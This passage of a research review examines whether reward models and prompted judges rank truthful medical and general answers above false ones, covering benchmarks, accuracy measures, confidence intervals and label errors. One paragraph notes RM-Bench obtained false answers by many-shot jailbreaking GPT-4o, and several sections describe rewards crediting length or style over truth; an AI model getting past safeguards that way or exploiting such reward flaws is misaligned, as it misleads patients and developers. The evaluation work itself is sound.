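But natural errors are harder to work with. A language model that gets the dosing schedule wrong may also write a vaguer answer, and then it's unclear whether the error or the vagueness lowered the score. Some questions also produce no usable comparison, because the answers are all true or all false. If three models answer each question, and each answer independently has a 45% chance of being false, this will happen for about 26% of questions. The real figure is probably higher, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

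Natural errors still deserve more weight in testing whether reward scores track truth in practice, because these are the errors that patients would see. Planted errors are more useful for finding out why a reward model fails.

### Labelling refusals and partly false answers

"Your pharmacist can tell you how often to take it" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, but refusals like this need a separate label. Suppose a reward model always scores the correct weekly answer above the incorrect daily one, and scores refusals below both. If half of the truthful answers in the test are refusals, its accuracy will be 50%, which doesn't show that it ranks the dosing schedules correctly. With a separate label, the researcher can report the model's accuracy on correct versus incorrect schedules separately from its accuracy on refusals versus incorrect schedules.

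Raters can easily mistake abstentions for incorrect answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study outside medicine, rechecked 468 replies that contained a refusal or a request for clarification and relabelled 247 of them as abstentions. The raters had called many of those 247 incorrect. Two raters had both labelled 19 of these replies, and both had called all 19 incorrect, so high agreement between raters does not prove that their labels are right.

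A partly false answer counts as untruthful, so two answers that both contain falsehoods don't form a truthful–untruthful pair, even if one error is trivial and the other deadly. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) also labels partly false answers untruthful, and adds that true extra details don't count against an answer. Two people who applied these rules to the same 300 answers to general questions reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81.

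Automatic labelling often breaks this rule. A common method compares each answer with a short reference answer. If the reference is just "once a week", a strict comparison will label an answer that also mentions blood tests as false, because the reference doesn't support that claim. This problem affects longer truthful answers most. Valjakka and colleagues found that language models' labels were usually closer to human ones when the models were instructed to look for false claims instead of unsupported ones.

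Experts still need to check at least a sample. In the cardiology study, only 284 of 606 flagged instances were real errors. Another 235 were mistakes by the automatic checker, and 37 came from differences between versions of the guidelines.

### Four accuracy measures

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to the methotrexate question. The truthful ones get 3.1 and 1.0, and the untruthful ones get 2.0 and 0.5.

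Pairwise accuracy is the share of truthful–untruthful pairs in which the truthful answer scores higher. Suppose a reward model scores two truthful answers 3.1 and 1.0, and two untruthful answers 2.0 and 0.5. The truthful answer scores higher in every pair except 1.0 against 2.0, so pairwise accuracy is three out of four, or 75%, against a chance level of 50%. Best-of-N selection would show the patient the highest-scoring answer, which is truthful. But if the language model hadn't generated that answer, the patient would have seen the untruthful one that scored 2.0.

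Best-of-four accuracy is the share of sets in which the one truthful answer scores higher than all three untruthful ones. RewardBench 2 mostly uses sets of this kind. With random scores, the truthful answer would come first 25% of the time. (The set above has two truthful answers out of four, so random scores would put a truthful one first half the time.) Best-of-four accuracy can differ sharply from pairwise accuracy. If the truthful answer scores 1.5 and the others score 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, it scores higher than two of the three but doesn't come first. A reward model that did this on every question would have a pairwise accuracy of 67% and a best-of-four accuracy of zero.

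AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but it is easier to understand as a count of pairs. Farrow and colleagues use a paired version, which compares each truthful answer only with its untruthful partner on the same question:

Paired AUROC = (pairs the truthful answer wins + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Without ties, this is the same as pairwise accuracy. Scalar reward models rarely produce exact ties, but a prompted judge that scores answers out of ten often does. If a judge gives every answer a 7, its accuracy is 0% when ties count as failures and 50%, the same as random guessing, when they get half credit.

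Pooled AUROC uses the same formula but compares every truthful answer with every untruthful one in the whole test, including answers to different questions. The training loss doesn't make scores comparable between questions, so this can give a very different result, as in the following hypothetical scores:

| Question | Truthful answers | Untruthful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate | 11 | 10, 9, 8 |
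| Ibuprofen | −3, −4, −5 | −6 |

Within each question, every truthful answer scores higher than every untruthful one, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. Pooling the answers from both questions gives 16 pairs of a truthful and an untruthful answer. The truthful methotrexate answer, at 11, scores higher than all four untruthful answers, but the three truthful ibuprofen answers score higher only than the one at −6. Pooled accuracy is therefore seven out of 16, or 44%, which is below chance despite the perfect ranking within each question. Conversely, a reward model that can't distinguish truthful from untruthful answers to the same question can have pooled accuracy above chance if it scores answers to easy questions higher and more of those answers are true.

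The comparison within questions is relevant for choosing between answers to the same question. Pooled AUROC matters if a developer wants a single cut-off score below which the system withholds an answer.

### When a result is below chance

If a reward model has a measured pairwise accuracy of 46%, the number of pairs determines how strongly this suggests that its true accuracy is below 50%. For n independent pairs and a measured accuracy p, the usual 95% interval is approximately p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 pairs, this runs from about 39% to 53%, so the reward model could well be at chance or slightly above it. With 2,000 pairs, it runs from about 44% to 48%, which is good evidence of a result below chance. At a measured accuracy of 46%, the interval excludes 50% once there are roughly 600 independent pairs.

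Readers should be more cautious about significant results when a paper tests many reward models. If 40 models all have a true accuracy of exactly 50%, about one will score significantly below 50% by luck.

Pairs that share a question are not independent. In the set above, the answer that scored 3.1 is in two pairs, and if it had scored 0.3, both wins would have become losses. Answers to one question also tend to share an error, so a reward model that hasn't learned the methotrexate schedule may get every pair for that question wrong.

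Suppose a test has 100 questions with 20 pairs each, for 2,000 pairs in total. If the correlation between the results of two pairs on the same question is 0.2, the variance of the measured accuracy is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, times as large as for independent pairs. The 2,000 pairs then give only as much precision as about 417 independent pairs. The interval around 46% widens to 41–51%, so the result is no longer clearly below the 50% expected by chance.

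One remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws questions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the answers to each one. Once there are as many questions as in the original test, the researcher recalculates the accuracy. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. Farrow and colleagues did this for their clinical reviews, treating each pair of reviews as one cluster, and got an interval of 75.2–85.5% around their accuracy of 80.3%.

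Treating the 234 reviews as independent would have given almost the same interval, because the two reviewers' votes were barely correlated. They agreed on 69% of pairs, and with so many "yes" votes they would have agreed on about 68% by chance. Pairs that reuse the same answers and scores are probably more correlated than that.

### What wrong labels do to the result

Labels are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly, but 10% of pairs, chosen at random, have reversed labels. Its ranking matches the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so its measured accuracy is 82%.

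If a is the true accuracy and a share e of the labels is reversed at random, the measured accuracy is 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(a − 0.5). When 10% of the labels are reversed, every result moves a fifth of the way towards 50%, so a true accuracy of 40% becomes 42%. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, random errors can't turn a result above chance into one below it.

An error rate of about 10% in the labels is realistic. Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025) built *MedHal*, a large medical dataset, by planting errors, for example by turning the wrong options of exam questions into statements. Two doctoral students in medical fields checked 400 of the labels; one accepted 86.3% and the other 96.3%. For statements of general medical knowledge, which are closest to the answers considered here, they accepted only 78% and 90%. Many of the disputed statements were true in a narrow context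 or at one point in a patient's illness but not in general.

Such errors are not random, however, and systematic errors can push a result below 50%. If an automatic labeller calls detailed truthful answers false because they go beyond the reference, a reward model that rightly scores those answers higher will be marked wrong. With enough of these pairs, a good reward model could appear worse than guessing. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the most common source of wrong labels in the general tests it examined was the way the tests were constructed, which includes errors planted on purpose. A result below chance is therefore a reason to check the labels of the pairs that the reward model supposedly got wrong.

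### Scores that run the wrong way

A much simpler mistake can also produce a result below chance. Reward models give higher scores to better answers, but many detectors give higher scores to answers that are more likely to be false. Confusing these conventions, or swapping the truthful and untruthful labels, turns an AUROC of 0.70 into 0.30. Researchers can usually catch the mistake by scoring a few pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct answer and a string of nonsense.

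The figures published in *SelfCheck-Eval* are not an example of this kind of measurement, although they resemble one. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) trained four models on preferences between solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on 998 solutions to competition problems. They report an "AUC" of 86–88% for detecting wrong solutions and 13–17% for recognising correct ones. If these were AUROCs with the classes swapped, each model's two numbers would add up to 100%, but one model's add up to almost 105%.

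The paper's methods section defines AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, not the usual ROC curve. On this measure, random scores give an AUC roughly equal to the share of solutions in the class being detected. Only 137 of the 998 solutions were fully correct, so chance is about 14% for correct solutions and 86% for the rest. On these figures, the models were close to chance at detecting both classes, although Muhammed and colleagues conclude that the models are good at catching errors and bad at recognising correct work.

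## Results on general factual questions

Researchers have mostly tested reward models on general questions, from the rules of cricket to graduate-level chemistry. Three public benchmarks compare the scores that reward models give to correct and incorrect answers to such questions. The results give a first idea of how well published reward models do when answers are labeled for correctness instead of preference, though none of them is a medical finding.

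### RewardBench 2

For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took questions from people's unreleased conversations with a chatbot, so reward models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered the questions both normally and with instructions to make subtle factual errors. Some of the errors aren't very subtle, such as a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes in an answer about cricket.

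GPT-4o labelled the answers accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers assembled sets of one accurate and three inaccurate answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set, and the researchers dropped the sets where the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. This is a weaker check than two independent labels, which is how the paper's main text describes it. A set can pass even if its "accurate" answer contains a falsehood, as long as Claude picks that answer over the other three. People only spot-checked the results.

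Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models and list the 21 with the best overall averages. On factuality, those 21 scored between 67.4% and 87.2%, with a median of 76.2%, compared with a chance level of 25%. The best was LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, which the paper classes as a language model acting as a judge. The best scalar model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 84.6%. Two older models from the same popular off-the-shelf series, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 73.7% and 69.9%. The paper's main table lists 475 factuality items, but its appendix counts 482, of which 213 have natural errors and 269 have planted ones.

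Pairwise accuracy would be at least as high as these figures. At the median score, the accurate answer beats all three others in 76.2% of sets. In the remaining 23.8%, it loses to at least one but may still beat two. Ignoring ties, pairwise accuracy is therefore between 76% and 92%.

Malik and colleagues also built versions of the test with only natural errors, only planted errors, or both. Natural errors were the hardest for reward models, but the paper doesn't give the size of the gap. Since planted errors make up more than half of the final test, its scores probably overstate reward models' accuracy somewhat. For example, if a model with the median score got 85% of the planted items right, it would have got about 65% of the natural ones right.

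The researchers also compared sets written by one language model with sets written by several. They report no clear overall difference in difficulty between their ways of combining answers. This is compatible with natural errors being hardest if the gap was modest, or if they were referring only to who wrote the answers. Scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85, so the reward models would rank in much the same order on any of them, although scores could still be higher on some versions than on others.

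### How an average can hide poor factuality

The overall RewardBench 2 score is the unweighted average of six scores, which cover factuality, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions, staying on topic, and treating equally good answers alike. A 12-point drop in factuality therefore lowers the average by only 2 points, and a gain elsewhere can easily offset it.

This happened when Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models. They started from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and used two different collections of preference pairs:

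| Training pairs | Average | Factuality | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 70.5% | 62.5% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Tulu | 69.4% | 75.4% | 86.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who went by the average would choose the model trained on Skywork pairs, which scores 13 points lower on factuality than the one trained on Tulu pairs. The researchers trained five starting models on each collection separately, and in every case the Skywork version had a higher average but scored 8.5 to 12.9 points lower on factuality. The Skywork collection contains about 80,000 pairs that its makers selected from existing datasets to do well on existing benchmarks, while GPT-4o labelled the 270,000 Tulu pairs. Training on both collections gave an average of 72.8% and a factuality score of 74.3%, so a developer doesn't have to give up much of either.

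Prompted judges show the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4 (77.7% against 76.5%) but a far lower factuality score (67.4% against 82.7%).

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predict how well they select answers to questions from seven other tests. One language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its choices, and of the benchmark's six parts, factuality had the highest correlation. However, most of the seven tests were about mathematics, coding, reasoning or general chat, and the correlation was relatively low for PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The evidence that the factuality score predicts the choice of true answers is therefore weaker than the 0.87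 correlation suggests.

The scores were less useful for choosing a reward model to train with. Training with a reward model that averaged 72.9% raised a policy's test results only from 54.1 to 54.5, while training with one that averaged 49.8% raised them to 60.2. Only the lower-scoring reward model was built from the same language model as the policy. Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between the language models behind the policy and the reward model was a general problem in training.

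### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, checked the answers and controlled their style more carefully. For the chat part of the test, they started with 519 questions involving world knowledge. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each and then a version with a factual error. The researchers got the errors by many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of behaviour that a model would normally avoid. People then checked that the first answer was correct and that the second contained an error, which left 183 questions.

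The paper's table of the dataset lists 129 questions instead of 183. Chen and colleagues and *RightDiff* (2026) both use the benchmark and also give 129. The published percentages, however, fit 183.

An example from the paper resembles the two methotrexate answers. It pairs a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat with a false one that differs only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the false one 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this 0.01 difference corresponds to a 50.2% chance that a rater prefers the correct sentence. Adding a clause to the end of the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct sentence.

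Liu and colleagues produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. They compared every correct version with every false one, which gives nine comparisons per question. In three of them the styles match, in three the false answer has the more elaborate style, and in three the correct answer does. Chance level is 50% throughout. These are the chat results for four of the 36 models, with medians calculated from the full list:

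| Model | False answer more elaborate | Same style | Correct answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 80.0% | 94.7% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 52.1% | 75.4% | 86.2% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 80.3% | 82.7% | 72.9% |
| SteerLM-70B | 68.9% | 60.5% | 41.4% |
| Median of 36 models | 23.9% | 68.5% | 90.6% |

When the true and false answers had matching styles, the typical model did clearly better than chance. When the false answer had the more elaborate style, 29 of the 36 models scored below 50%, and the typical one picked the false answer about three times out of four. The paper's abstract reports 46.6% for the Skywork model, but that figure is an average over chat, mathematics, code and safety. The model scored 33.9% on chat, and its safety score, which works out to about 93%, raised the average.

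A high score in the first column may reflect a preference for short, plain answers. SteerLM-70B seems to have this preference, since it did well there but fell below chance when the correct answer was the elaborate one. A model that ignored style would have similar scores in all three columns. SOLAR comes closest of the four, though it is a chat model rather than an ordinary reward model. Liu and colleagues calculated its scores from the probability it assigns to each answer.

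Answers in the same-style column still differ in length. Among detailed plain answers, the false ones averaged 406 tokens (words or parts of words) and the correct ones 351, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher would get some of these comparisons wrong. With only 183 questions, the margin of error on a score of 80% could be as large as 6 points either way, so small gaps between models mean little.

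### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Both of these tests rely at least partly on planted errors. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object that such errors don't look like the ones reward models have to score in use. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes a correctness test that uses mistakes language models made on their own. Four models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) answered each question 32 times.

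The questions come from five existing tests with known solutions. Two mainly test knowledge. MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of academic subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Both are multiple-choice, so software can compare an answer's chosen option with the official solution. The researchers discarded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and in most cases also those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers. That left 2,555 questions, about 500 from each test. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs of answers per question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

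The nine reward models in the main results had a median accuracy of 67% on MMLU-Pro and 57% on GPQA, where chance is 50%. Athene-RM-70B had the highest accuracy of the nine on both, with 77% and 59%. Claude 3.5, prompted to act as a judge, scored 81% and 63% with one set of instructions but 66% and 56% with the other.

A score of 57% is poor but probably better than chance. With about 2,500 pairs and a correlation of 0.2 between pairs on the same question, the 95% interval is roughly 54–60%. The labels may partly explain the low score. If a language model guesses the right option but defends it with nonsense, its answer is still labeled "correct", so a reward model that scores the answer lower for its reasoning is counted as wrong on that pair. Frick and colleagues removed questions with very few correct answers partly for this reason, but that can't remove every lucky guess.

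PPE includes the word-count check that MedHallu lacks. A rule that always picks the longer answer scored 48% on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so length did not help reward models identify the correct answers. Length did help predict the human votes on chatbot answers that PPE includes as a separate dataset. On the votes about English questions, the same rule scored 61%, close to the 63% of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

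Several off-the-shelf models appear in more than one of the three benchmarks:

| Model | RewardBench 2, factuality (chance 25%) | RM-Bench chat, same style (50%) | PPE, MMLU-Pro (50%) | PPE, GPQA (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9% | 80.0% | 64% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.7% | – | 54% | 53% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | – | 80.7% | 62% | 55% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | – | 75.4% | 70% | 57% |

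The three models with results on both RM-Bench and PPE all did worse on PPE. This fits the finding that natural errors are harder to detect, but PPE's questions are also harder, especially in GPQA, so the table can't separate the two explanations. The ranking of models also depends on the benchmark, since the larger Skywork model scores about 4 points higher than the smaller one on RewardBench 2 but 10 points lower on MMLU-Pro. One good factuality score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will do well on a different kind of factual question.

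### Results from 2026

The RM-Bench and PPE scores are from 2024, and the RewardBench 2 scores are from 2025. The false answers mostly come from language models of 2024, and current models probably make fewer mistakes that are easy to spot. Researchers still use these tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses both RewardBench 2 and PPE's correctness questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports factuality separately, but it sets aside 100 questions from each part of RewardBench 2 to develop its judging method. Its factuality results cover only the remaining 375 or so questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

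A retest of ten reward models casts some doubt on the top RewardBench 2 rankings. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, rewrote questions from six existing tests, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from a pool of 20 language models. For each pair of reward models, they picked the ten pairs of answers on which the two models' scores disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer in each pair was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average on RewardBench 2, came last, agreeing with Claude in 24.9% of its cases. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%.

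The Skywork model's 24.9% is the share of its most extreme disagreements with the other nine reward models in which Claude preferred the same answer it did. This isn't comparable with an ordinary accuracy score. When two models prefer opposite answers, Claude's choice counts one as right and the other as wrong, so average agreement has to be 50%, and the ten published figures average 49.9%. The 24.9% is therefore weak evidence of the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs. Claude was also judging overall quality, so some of the disagreements may have had nothing to do with facts. The result is still a reason not to choose a reward model based on one leaderboard alone.

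Rewards designed specifically for factuality can fail in similar ways. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that several such rewards credited length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that benchmarks measure. The reward from one method, FLAME, scored the original language model's answers above those of the FLAME-trained model.

### The closest test to choosing medical answers

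PPE's correctness test is the closest to best-of-N selection, where a developer chooses among several answers from one policy, with whatever mistakes that policy makes. RewardBench 2 usually mixes answers from different language models, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on. When one policy writes all the answers, that bias should affect them about equally. RM-Bench also takes its answers from one model, but their errors were added deliberately.

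A medical version of PPE would need labels that judge the whole answer, not just the chosen option. An answer could correctly choose "once a week" for methotrexate and then tell the patient that blood tests are unnecessary. PPE would label that answer correct, even though a pharmacist who read all of it would label it untruthful.

The other change is for a medical test to keep questions that a policy almost always answers correctly, which PPE's filter normally removes as too easy. Suppose a policy gives the correct weekly schedule in 31 of its 32 answers and the wrong daily one in the last. If a reward model scored the daily answer highest, patients would see it every time, compared with once in 32 times if answers were picked at random. There is some evidence of this risk in PPE's coding questions, where many reward models chose worse answers when given more candidates. The test should report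 how often the selected answer is false, next to the rate for an answer picked at random.

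## Results on medical answers

A limited literature search found no medical version of PPE and no study that measured how often an off-the-shelf scalar reward model scores truthful medical answers above untruthful ones. Such a study may still exist, because the search didn't cover every paper that uses Med-HALT, MedQA or HealthBench, three well-known medical test sets.

The missing test would take little work, because a published reward model could score MedHallu's 10,000 pairs of answers without any new labelling. Pandit and colleagues tested only prompted language models on these pairs. TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which people often answer with misconceptions, include some about health. *BioMistral* (2024) uses those health questions to test how truthfully medical language models answer, but does not test how a reward model scores the answers.

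Farrow and colleagues come closer to measuring this by comparing scores for correct and false answers to 195 medical questions. The correct answer scored higher in 77.4% of pairs, tied in 3.6% and scored lower in 19.0%, which gives a paired AUROC of 0.79 (95% interval 0.74–0.85). However, a language model produced the scores by grading each answer against a list of criteria. A scalar reward model has no such list, so its accuracy could be quite different.

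### Picking among exam answers

*UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. Language models answered each multiple-choice medical exam question several times, and a reward model picked one of the answers. An answer key shows whether the picked answer was correct. As in PPE, the wrong answers are mistakes the models made themselves.

The researchers compared two reward models with two simpler methods. Greedy decoding produces one answer by always taking the most probable next piece of text. Majority voting samples several answers and takes the option that most of them chose. One of the reward models was general-purpose (the results table calls it only "Gen.RM"), and the other was UltraMedRM-8B, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on medical preferences. These are the average shares of correct answers over nine sets of questions:

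| Model writing the answers | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | General reward model | Medical reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.56% | 71.45% | 62.89% | 71.40% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 82.66% | 83.71% | 81.38% | 83.74% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraMedical | 75.20% | 78.33% | 78.25% | 78.67% |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned on UltraMedical | 84.62% | 86.48% | 85.36% | 85.61% |

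For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the answers that the general reward model selected were 5.7 points less accurate than those from greedy decoding.

The reward model may have done worse than chance, meaning worse than picking one of the sampled answers at random, but the table doesn't include the sampled answers' average accuracy, which is needed to confirm this. Sampled answers tend to be somewhat less accurate than greedy ones. If they were right 66% of the time on average, the reward model did worse than chance, but if they were right only 61% of the time, it did slightly better. A drop of 5.7 points seems large for sampling alone, so a result below chance is plausible for this one model.

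Zhang and colleagues tested 14 combinations of language model and training method. The general reward model's picks were more accurate than greedy decoding in six combinations and less accurate in eight, though two of those eight differences were only 0.01 points. The picks were more accurate than greedy decoding for all four models that had only been through ordinary fine-tuning on medical answers, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. They were less accurate than the majority vote in all 14 combinations.

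The medical reward model beat the general one in all 14 cases, though often by less than a point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models outperform majority voting when the answers come from 8B models. This overstates the results, since the medical reward model beat majority voting in only four of those seven comparisons and the general one in none.

Small gaps in the table mean little. The 14 cases share the same questions and the same two reward models, so they aren't 14 independent results. The averages have no margins of error, and they weight every set of questions equally even though the sets differ greatly in size.

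### UltraMedical's preference benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark called Medical RewardBench, which is unrelated to the Med-RewardBench discussed below. They started with about 100,000 medical questions, including exam questions, questions about research papers and open-ended clinical questions. Eight language models answered each question, and GPT-4 scored and ranked the answers. The researchers then set aside 1,000 pairs of answers for testing.

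Three people with at least three years of research experience in biomedicine used academic search engines to check GPT-4's choices. They dropped pairs with two incorrect answers, and kept a pair only if at least two of them agreed on the label. When three people each choose between two answers, at least two must agree, so this rule can only remove pairs where someone declined to choose.

The 777 remaining pairs form four groups. Zhang and colleagues sorted most of them into 238 easy pairs, 196 hard pairs and 180 length-based pairs. The last 163 are the "human" pairs, on which the checkers overruled GPT-4. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the same answer as the final label, where chance is 50%:

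| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Human | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13b | 90.3% | 74.0% | 69.3% | 66.7% | 75.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 89.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 68.3% | 76.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 92.9% | 70.4% | 73.6% | 67.2% | 76.0% |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B | 95.8% | 72.7% | 74.9% | 70.6% | 78.5% |
| UltraMedRM-8B (medical) | 94.1% | 73.5% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 80.5% |

The top three are general off-the-shelf models that score each answer separately, whereas PairRM reads both answers together. All three are clearly above chance in every group. With 163 to 238 pairs per group, the margins of error are roughly 3 to 7 points either way.

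These labels measure preference, although the fact-checking makes them better than ordinary preference labels. Both answers in a pair can be truthful, with one simply clearer or more complete. Suppose 40% of the pairs contain one truthful and one untruthful answer, and the other 60% contain two truthful answers. A reward model that got 95% of the truthful–truthful pairs right but only 47.5% of the truthful–untruthful ones would score 76% overall. A model that got 60% of the truthful–truthful pairs and all of the truthful–untruthful ones right would get the same score. The overall score therefore doesn't show how well these models recognise medical falsehoods.

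Medical training helped mainly on the length-based pairs. UltraMedRM-8B got 139 of those 180 right, compared with 123 for Eurus, the best of the three general scalar models. On the hard pairs, it got 144 of 196 right, one fewer than UltraRM. This is disappointing if the hard pairs need the most medical knowledge, but they may be hard only because the two answers are about equally good.

The results on the human pairs are more encouraging. UltraMedRM-8B was trained on GPT-4's preferences, but it agreed with the checkers on 77.3% of the pairs where they had overruled GPT-4. If GPT-4 had made the same kinds of mistakes throughout the training data, the reward model should have learned to repeat them. Many of GPT-4's wrong labels were therefore probably closer to random errors, which partly cancel out over a large training set.

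General benchmark scores predicted medical scores poorly. On the original RewardBench, the general predecessor of RewardBench 2, FsfairX averaged 85.3% and UltraRM 67.6%, but their scores on the medical pairs differed by less than one point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have overfitted their models to general tests. This is plausible, but noisy medical labels could also have narrowed the gap by limiting how high the models could score.

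### Med-RewardBench

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had doctors judge accuracy separately from other qualities. The benchmark has 1,026 cases covering 13 parts of the body. Each case has a medical image, a question about it and two answers from a pool of twelve language models that can read images. To favour difficult questions, the researchers kept those that fewer than three of five small models answered correctly.

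Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience chose the better of two answers on each of six criteria: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. The accuracy label shows which answer they thought was more correct, not whether either was true. Ding and colleagues checked the doctors' consistency and report that at least two of the three agreed on every item, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two options.

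The benchmark tests 32 language models prompted to act as judges, but no scalar reward models. Ding and colleagues report that the models typically agree with the doctors about 55% of the time on the accuracy criterion, where chance is 50%. Medians calculated from the detailed scores of 31 models are 57% for abdominal images, 62.5% for brain, 57% for breast and 60% for chest. OpenAI's o1 scored between 65% and 69% on accuracy for these four types of image.

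The paper's main results are for overall quality, not accuracy. The top model was o1 with 68.9%, followed by Qwen2-VL-72B with 65.3%, and most others scored between 50% and 65%. The five models built for medicine scored between 51% and 58%.

One printed example shows how a judge can make a mistake. The question is what an image of blood vessels in the retina mainly shows. Answer A says that the vessels are abnormal, while answer B only identifies the vessels and explains what they do. GPT-4o chose B on every criterion, including accuracy, and its explanation credited B with covering possible abnormalities and blockages, which B does not mention.

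The exact figures may be unreliable. Most of the published percentages fit a total of about 760 pairs instead of 1,026; the brain scores, for example, are multiples of 1/56, although the paper lists 80 brain cases. Gemini 1.5's accuracy of 60.02% on brain images doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 80 or fewer pairs. The six abdominal scores of LLaVA-Med, a medical model, are identical to those of MiniCPM-V2-6, a general one, which suggests a copying error.

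Even without these problems, the results for single organs would be imprecise, because a score of 60% on 51 to 79 pairs has a margin of error of 11 to 13 points. The safest reading is that prompted models from around 2024 were only modestly better than chance at picking the answer that doctors thought more accurate. These results cover questions about images, so they can't be applied to text answers about drug doses.

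### Finding faulty steps

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can locate errors inside a chain of reasoning. It draws on seven sets of medical questions. Each of 6,500 test questions has a correct chain of reasoning and an altered copy in which language models planted errors of up to three kinds. The altered chains average about nine steps, roughly three of which contain an error.

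In one example, the altered chain includes a made-up blood test result, and later steps depend on it. The chain still ends with the correct diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma, so it would be marked correct against an answer key.

The benchmark uses 14 types of error, including repeating a step unnecessarily and leaving out a safety check, so a chain can count as faulty without asserting anything untrue. In the type closest to an untruthful answer, a language model replaced a medical fact with a false one.

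A team of 86 doctors from Chinese hospitals reviewed the labels. In a sample that two doctors reviewed independently, they agreed on 84.7% of steps (0.69 after correction for chance). But Zheng and colleagues adopted a doctor's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they excluded the 1,600 questions where this vote failed. This filtering probably removed many errors that doctors can see and language models can't, which makes the benchmark easier for language models.

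The main score, called PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognising correct steps. The two rates below explain the results better:

| Model | Faulty steps flagged | Correct steps accepted | Average of the two rates | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (prompted) | 79.0% | 74.3% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (prompted) | 82.5% | 69.1% | 75.8% | 73.7% |
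| Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 | 83.8% | 39.9% | 61.9% | 56.1% |
| Meditron3-8B (prompted) | 9.7% | 96.4% | 53.1% | 46.8% |
| QwQ-32B (prompted) | 85.7% | 15.9% | 50.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on this benchmark | 75.7% | 95.2% | 85.5% | 86.6% |

A model that marked steps at random would average 50% over the two rates. QwQ-32B finds more faulty steps than GPT-5.4, but only because it marks nearly every step as faulty. Meditron3-8B, a medical language model, marks too few steps as faulty.

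Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 is a published medical process reward model trained with the help of retrieved medical documents. Out of 100 steps, 36 of them faulty (roughly the share in the altered chains), it would flag 30 of the faulty steps and accept about 26 of the 64 correct ones. It would get about 56 steps right, fewer than the 64 it would get by accepting every step.

This model does better than guessing, even though its accuracy is near 55%. It flags 84% of faulty steps and 60% of correct ones, so a flag is some evidence of an error. If one faulty and one correct step are drawn at random, and the model gets half credit when it marks both the same way, it scores about 62%. Its main fault is rejecting far too many steps. Zheng and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for all process reward models, so a different threshold might give a better balance.

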